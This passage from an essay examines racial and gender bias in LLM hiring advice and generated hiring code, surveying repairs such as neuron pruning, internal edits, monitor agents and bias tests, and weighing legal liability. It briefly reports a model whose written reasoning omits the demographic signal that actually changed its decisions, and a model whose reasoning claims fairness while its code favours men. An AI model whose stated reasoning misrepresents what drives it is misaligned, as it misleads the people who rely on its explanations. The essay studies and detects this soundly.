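4. They set the remaining neurons to zero, which researchers call pruning.

The result depended on which prompts they had used to find the neurons:

| Prompts used to find the neurons | Bias in price advice afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (no pruning) | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 |
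| Other kinds of advice, such as tax help, hobbies and saving | −0.37 |

Pruning for one product almost eliminated the bias for that product, but pruning based on other kinds of advice removed only a little over a third of it. In every version, at least 98% of the answers stayed within the original range of prices, so the pruned model could still do this task.

Ma and colleagues infer that the model holds racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in forms tied to a particular context. They argue that the law should hold deployers responsible, because developers cannot anticipate every context, while deployers know how they use the model. Applying this to *Mobley v. Workday*, they suggest that a company supplying Workday with a general-purpose model would be a less effective target than Workday itself, unless the supplier can get data about hiring from Workday's use of the model.

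One of the authors, the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, takes a more moderate position in Stanford University's *New study takes novel approach to mitigating bias in LLMs* (2025). He sees good reasons to hold developers accountable for some of the harm but wants the law to focus on the companies that use the models.

### How far this supports deployer liability

The experiment covers one small model and one family of repairs. Stanford University lists hiring among the scenarios, but the paper itself lists only purchases, services, activities and finance. All of its prompts call for a number rather than code.

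The comparison across contexts is also uneven, because the researchers removed only neurons that appeared in all nine prompts about other kinds of advice and so changed less of the model than in the other tests. This smaller change may partly explain the weaker result, even if the bias was in much the same place. Researchers are still checking whether pruning finds the right neurons. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) switches neurons off mainly to test whether they cause a model's reaction to demographic details, and it measures the model's general abilities before and after.

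Even if the finding holds for larger models, the legal conclusion that deployers should make the repairs doesn't quite follow. The experiment is better evidence that repairs must suit the context. A developer cannot foresee every use of its model, but it can easily foresee hiring, so it can write several hundred hiring prompts and look for the neurons that matter in those. The recruiter's employer knows its own jobs and applicants, but it cannot prune a commercial model that runs on someone else's computers.

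The exception for developers with data is also much wider for code than for price advice. A developer can discover that a script gives men five points by asking its own model for hiring scripts and reading them, without data from any employer. The argument for deployer liability is stronger for the gap script, because only the employer can find out whether recent practice matters in a particular job.

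### An edit that carried over to hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with a different repair. As a model reads, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Concepts such as race and sex often correspond to a direction in the space these numbers describe. The researchers found each direction by comparing the model's average state for one group with its average state for the other. They then moved the state to the midpoint between the groups:

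$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here *v* is the model's state, *u* is the direction for race or sex, and *b* is the midpoint. After the edit, the state has the same value along that direction for every applicant.

They tested this on models that screened real résumés under different names. Telling a model to ignore race and sex worked well when the prompt was simple. But when they added details such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

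The internal edit reduced the difference to less than 2.5% in every test, and usually to less than 1%. The researchers had derived the directions from short invented scenarios, so the edit carried over to a new setting. It also worked when the only clue to race was a proxy, membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

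These results weaken but don't disprove the claim that no general repair is possible. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had tried a related edit on a smaller model, Gemma 2B. The edit reduced racial bias by 37% to 57%, but changing only the format of the prompt could change how the model represented race. Karvonen and Marks edited only open-weight models, because the method needs access to a model's internal state. They studied two races and two sexes, but not age or disability.

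*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined 29 models across 177 occupations and found that they favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Alignment, the training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, contributed to both effects. A developer that checked only for race and sex bias could therefore miss harm to disabled applicants. Because developers do this training, the findings also imply that they bear more responsibility for hiring bias than Ma and colleagues' account suggests.

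Employers also contribute, because the wording of a job advertisement can change which candidates a model prefers, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Inclusive wording led models to favour non-white candidates, while coded language about cultural fit had the opposite effect. The study concludes that no single policy for reducing bias will suit every case.

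An employer that runs an open-weight model can also undo the developer's work. Companies often delete part of a model so that it fits on cheaper hardware. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested this on three models using Wanda, the scoring method that Ma and colleagues had adapted for a different purpose. After 70% of the weights were removed, the models gave stereotyped answers to 47% to 59% of the test questions they had answered without bias before. An employer that makes such a change should have to test the result, since the developer has no chance to.

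In all these studies, the model gave answers or judged people directly. None tested whether an internal edit would stop a model from putting `is_male` in a list of columns.

### Checking the code with a separate agent

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and check the code it writes. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* proposes a "Fairness Monitor Agent", which adds further language model calls around the model that writes the code.

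Before the model writes any code, one agent reads the task and makes one list of facts the task explicitly requires and another of facts the code must not use. Anything the task doesn't call for goes on the second list. The study chose this default because a program that wrongly excludes a useful fact will work badly, which a later check can detect, while a program that wrongly includes a protected trait may appear to work perfectly. Once the model has written the code, a reviewer compares it with the lists, and a repairer rewrites any function that violates them. The cycle runs up to three times.

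On the study's 343 tasks, the share of biased functions fell from 48.40% to 16.91%, a reduction of 65.1%. The functions also made better use of the relevant facts. Age bias fell from 27.99% to 3.50% and gender bias from 4.08% to 0.58%, but bias about employment status fell only from 22.16% to 16.62%. The reviewer tended to treat employment status as relevant when it appeared next to income, because it had the same assumptions as the model that wrote the code.

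In a separate experiment, the researchers had models play a software team, including a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester. When the team had no instructions about fairness, 24.49% of its functions were biased. When the researchers told every member to consider fairness and avoid social bias, the figure rose to 31.06%. The study suggests that sharing the responsibility led each member to leave it to the others.

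That explanation is speculative, and the increase is uncertain. The researchers ran each task once in each condition and got about 290 working programs from each. The difference is about 1.8 standard deviations, so it could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the instruction did not help.

Deciding in advance which columns of data the code may use made a clearer difference. In teams without a tester, also removing the requirements engineer raised the share of biased functions from 20.78% to 36.97%. These experiments all used GPT-3.5, so the figures may not apply to current models, but they are a reason to assign that decision to one identifiable step.

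### Repairing the reasoning before the code

Sun and colleagues look for bias in the reasoning that a model writes before its code. Their method, ProbeDebias, appends a fixed sentence stating that the reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes. A small add-on, trained on labelled examples, makes this sentence easy for the model to predict after biased reasoning and hard to predict after fair reasoning. If the sentence is easy to predict, a second model shortens the reasoning and removes the bias, and the original model writes its code from the new version.

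Across five models, this reduced the average share of biased functions from 56% to 9%, with almost no loss of code quality. Showing the models examples of unbiased code lowered the share to 20%, but the quality score fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Chen and colleagues also use examples. In two of their three, the trait remains an input but doesn't affect the decision, so that the model doesn't simply learn to delete it.

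ProbeDebias did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained it on hiring, college admissions and medical treatment. On 32 tasks from another benchmark, with new subjects such as housing and public benefits, it reduced the share of biased programs only from 60.0% to 54.4%. Ma and colleagues found something similar with pruning. But ProbeDebias worked well on hiring, so a developer that trains a repair specifically on hiring code has some reason to expect good results there.

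The method also does not change the code when the reasoning looks fair. In one of the study's examples, a model reasoned that it should avoid disadvantaging any group, then wrote a function that gave an extra point to applicants who were male or belonged to a minority. A check on the reasoning would probably miss that rule, which a check on the finished code would catch.

### What each safeguard would catch

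A developer can combine such repairs with simpler safeguards. They differ in which of the three scripts they would stop:

| Safeguard | Bonus script | Gap script | Trained script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the request | Only if the user asks for the preference | No, unless the user states a discriminatory purpose | Only if the user asks to score people by sex |
| A warning about the specific rule | Yes, if someone reads it | Only if the model recognises the proxy | Yes, if someone reads it |
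| Leaving protected traits out by default | Yes | No | Stops direct use of sex, but not proxies |
| Supplying a test with the code | Yes, if someone runs it | Yes, with enough applicants | Yes, after training |
| A usage policy | No, unless the developer enforces it | No, unless the developer enforces it | No, unless the developer enforces it |

Refusal is an appropriate response to a request like Piantadosi's, but it does little to prevent discrimination when a recruiter innocently asks for a ranking. A model that refused whenever the data included a column for sex would also block useful work, including code that compares men's and women's pass rates. Refusals can also be inconsistent, as ChatGPT's were between English and Mandarin.

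A warning has legal as well as practical consequences. If the model writes above the code that the script gives men five points, the employer can't plausibly claim that nobody knew. A general reminder to check for bias is much less useful, because a recruiter who can't read Python won't know where to look. Even the specific warning shouldn't earn the developer much credit, since the developer could have had the model leave out the five points.

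Leaving traits out by default is the strongest simple measure for the bonus script, and it would block very little legitimate hiring code. The user could still ask for the column to test the results. The Fairness Monitor Agent's default goes further and might even catch the gap script, because the recruiter never said that career gaps should count. But the agent's difficulty with employment status suggests that a language model could accept the gap rule as relevant to the job.

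A test supplied with the code doesn't require the model to recognise the problem. The assistant could add a few lines to the bonus or gap script:

```python
swap = {"male": "female", "female": "male"}
changed = sum(score(a) != score({**a, "sex": swap[a["sex"]]}) for a in applicants)
print(changed, "scores depend on sex")

for sex in ("male", "female"):
    group = [a for a in applicants if a["sex"] == sex]
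    print(sex, sum(score(a) >= cutoff for a in group) / len(group))
```

The first part of the test reports that all 200 applicants' scores depend on sex in the bonus script. It reports none for the gap script, but the second part prints pass rates of 0.40 and 0.25 for the earlier pool of 120 men and 80 women. Someone still has to run the test and understand it. A model could make this easier by running the test itself when it has the data and giving the result in plain words.

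A usage policy does not by itself detect discriminatory code. A recruiter who looks over the ranking would satisfy OpenAI's requirement of human review, even if the script gave men extra points. Ma and colleagues note that opaque governance can undermine accountability under such policies. A policy may still give the developer more legal protection than a working safeguard would, because Colorado's act makes a usage policy a condition of its exemption for chatbots.

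### Why deleting a column is not enough

A developer that leaves sex out of hiring scripts by default solves only part of the problem. Kim, the law professor whose theory of classification bias came up earlier, reports in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that computer scientists agree that hiding race or sex from a model does not prevent discriminatory effects. For example, Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool marked down graduates of women's colleges even though it did not distinguish between male and female applicants.

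Deleting the column for sex can even make the results worse. Suppose that 30 women and 10 men at a firm had long career gaps. The men with gaps later scored 20 points lower on a performance review than other men, while the women with gaps did just as well as other women. Without the column for sex, the data show only that the 40 people with gaps scored 5 points lower on average, so a script trained on the data takes about 5 points off everyone with a gap. That penalises the 30 women, even though their gaps don't predict how well they work.

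A script with data on each applicant's sex could apply the penalty only to men, but the law bars employers from scoring people differently by sex, as *Manhart* shows. The employer would do better to stop scoring the gap and test applicants' skills directly. But it could discover the problem only by comparing the script's errors for men and women, which requires data on sex.

This is why Kim warns against discarding such data. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, similarly told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that it is hard to be fair without knowing how an algorithm affects different groups. Ajunwa's plan to store such data separately would let an employer check the results without giving the script the data.

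### Whether correcting bias is itself discrimination

An employer that uses data on race or sex to correct a script may worry that the correction is unlawful. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) argues that courts are likely to treat many technical methods for making algorithms fairer as "algorithmic affirmative action". Ho and Xiang cite university admissions cases in which courts increasingly rejected fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions has since made that concern more serious. They see a possible defence in government contracting cases, where courts have long allowed some explicit preferences.

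Kim thinks this debate should start with whether a correction discriminates against anyone, which a court should ask before considering whether affirmative-action law justifies the correction. Employers may lawfully collect demographic data and try to recruit from a more diverse pool. Likewise, she argues, a designer who fixes gaps in the data or reconsiders what the model should predict does not prefer one person over another because of race.

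Her argument relies on the many choices designers make about data, columns and goals when they build a model. Several models may perform equally well but rank individuals differently, so no single correct ranking exists before someone considers fairness. An applicant who would have done better under one version therefore cannot necessarily claim that the employer took away something he was entitled to.

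The recruiter's firm can therefore run the gap script on old applications, see its effect on women and remove the deduction for everyone. It could also retrain the third script to predict job performance instead of past hiring decisions. It still could not give women extra points, because Title VII bans adjusted scores. Karvonen and Marks's internal edit seems closer to what the law permits, because it removes the same signal for every applicant, although the designer needs data on race and sex to find that signal.

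Kim's distinction is persuasive, but it may not protect an employer from the current federal government, because the Office of Legal Counsel objects even to neutral changes if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. For that reason, and to avoid New Haven's position in *Ricci*, an employer should correct the script before using it and keep evidence that the discarded rule did not predict good work.

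### A duty to search for a fairer rule

Several scholars would go beyond permitting such corrections and require companies to look for them. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), including Kim and Solon Barocas, argue that almost any prediction problem has many models that perform about equally well but make different mistakes. They therefore reject the common assumption that each problem has one best model, which can be made fairer only by making it less accurate.

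Suppose two versions of the trained script each predict performance correctly for 160 of 200 past employees. The first wrongly rejects 30 women and 10 men, and the second wrongly rejects 20 of each. The second is a less discriminatory alternative, but a company that looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find it. Developers already try different columns and settings as they build a model, so Black and colleagues think also comparing the effects on each group would add little work.

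Black and colleagues cite an independent review of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loans. The reviewer found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. After trying every possible subset of the model's inputs and adjusting other settings, the reviewer found versions that reduced the disparity and performed about as well. Black and colleagues accept that such a search will not always produce a large improvement, especially if the original model makes few mistakes.

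They would place the duty on those who develop and deploy predictive models in areas that civil-rights law covers. In a disparate-impact case, an employer would have to show that it reasonably searched for less harmful alternatives as part of proving business necessity. They argue that a practice is hardly "necessary" if an equally good but less harmful one was available. The applicant could still propose an alternative that the employer had missed.

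The case law gives this some support. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer must show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose as well with less racial impact. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, employers should look for alternatives when they validate a test. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), another appeals court held that the employer's burden includes ruling out other measures.

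However, section 703(k) separately requires the applicant to demonstrate an alternative, so a judge could object that the duty shifts a burden Congress gave the applicant onto the employer. Black and colleagues hoped the EEOC would adopt their reading in its guidance, but that is unlikely now that the agency has stopped pursuing these cases. For now, the duty would have to come from the courts or new legislation, including state law.

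The proposal suits the trained script better than the other two. Nobody has measured whether the gap script predicts anything, so an employer has no accuracy figure to compare alternatives with and would first have to justify the deduction. Even with the trained script, if a small firm compares 50 versions on records of 80 women, the one with the smallest disparity may have come out best by chance, and the firm would need to check it on other records.

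The duty to search would not clearly apply to the developer of the general-purpose model, which built no predictive model for hiring. It would fall on the recruiter's firm, which develops and deploys the script. But the coding assistant could do most of the searching by writing several versions of the script, testing them on the firm's past records and reporting the accuracy and pass rates of each. If developers made this the default response to requests for hiring code, even a firm with no programmers could make a reasonable search.

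### Passing information between developer and employer

These remedies depend on knowledge that is split between the developer and the employer. Raman and colleagues propose that developers disclose how their choices affect fairness and that deployers test their own systems, which fits this split well. The documentation duties in Colorado and the EU mostly help vendors that build products on a model, and would help the recruiter's firm very little.

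A developer could provide the most useful information with the script by listing the columns it uses, explaining why the model chose them, and pointing out any that may act as proxies for protected traits. The developer could also publish how often its model writes rules like those in the bonus and gap scripts, measured on realistic hiring requests and reported separately for each trait. A firm choosing between assistants would learn more from these figures than from a single fairness score.

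Employers also need to give information to developers. Ma and colleagues made their exception for developers that receive data from a deployer's use of the model, which could mean handing over sensitive facts about applicants. With code, the employer can often avoid that, because the developer can usually reproduce the problem from the request and the finished script, and neither needs to contain any applicant's details.

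Both companies nevertheless have a reason to stay silent. An employer that reports the bonus script creates a record that it used or nearly used a discriminatory rule. A developer that receives the report can no longer say it did not know, which would strengthen a claim that it had been careless or had aided later discrimination. California and Connecticut reduce this risk for employers by letting courts consider bias testing. An employer has little to fear from that record if it finds the five points before running the script on applicants, removes them and reports them.
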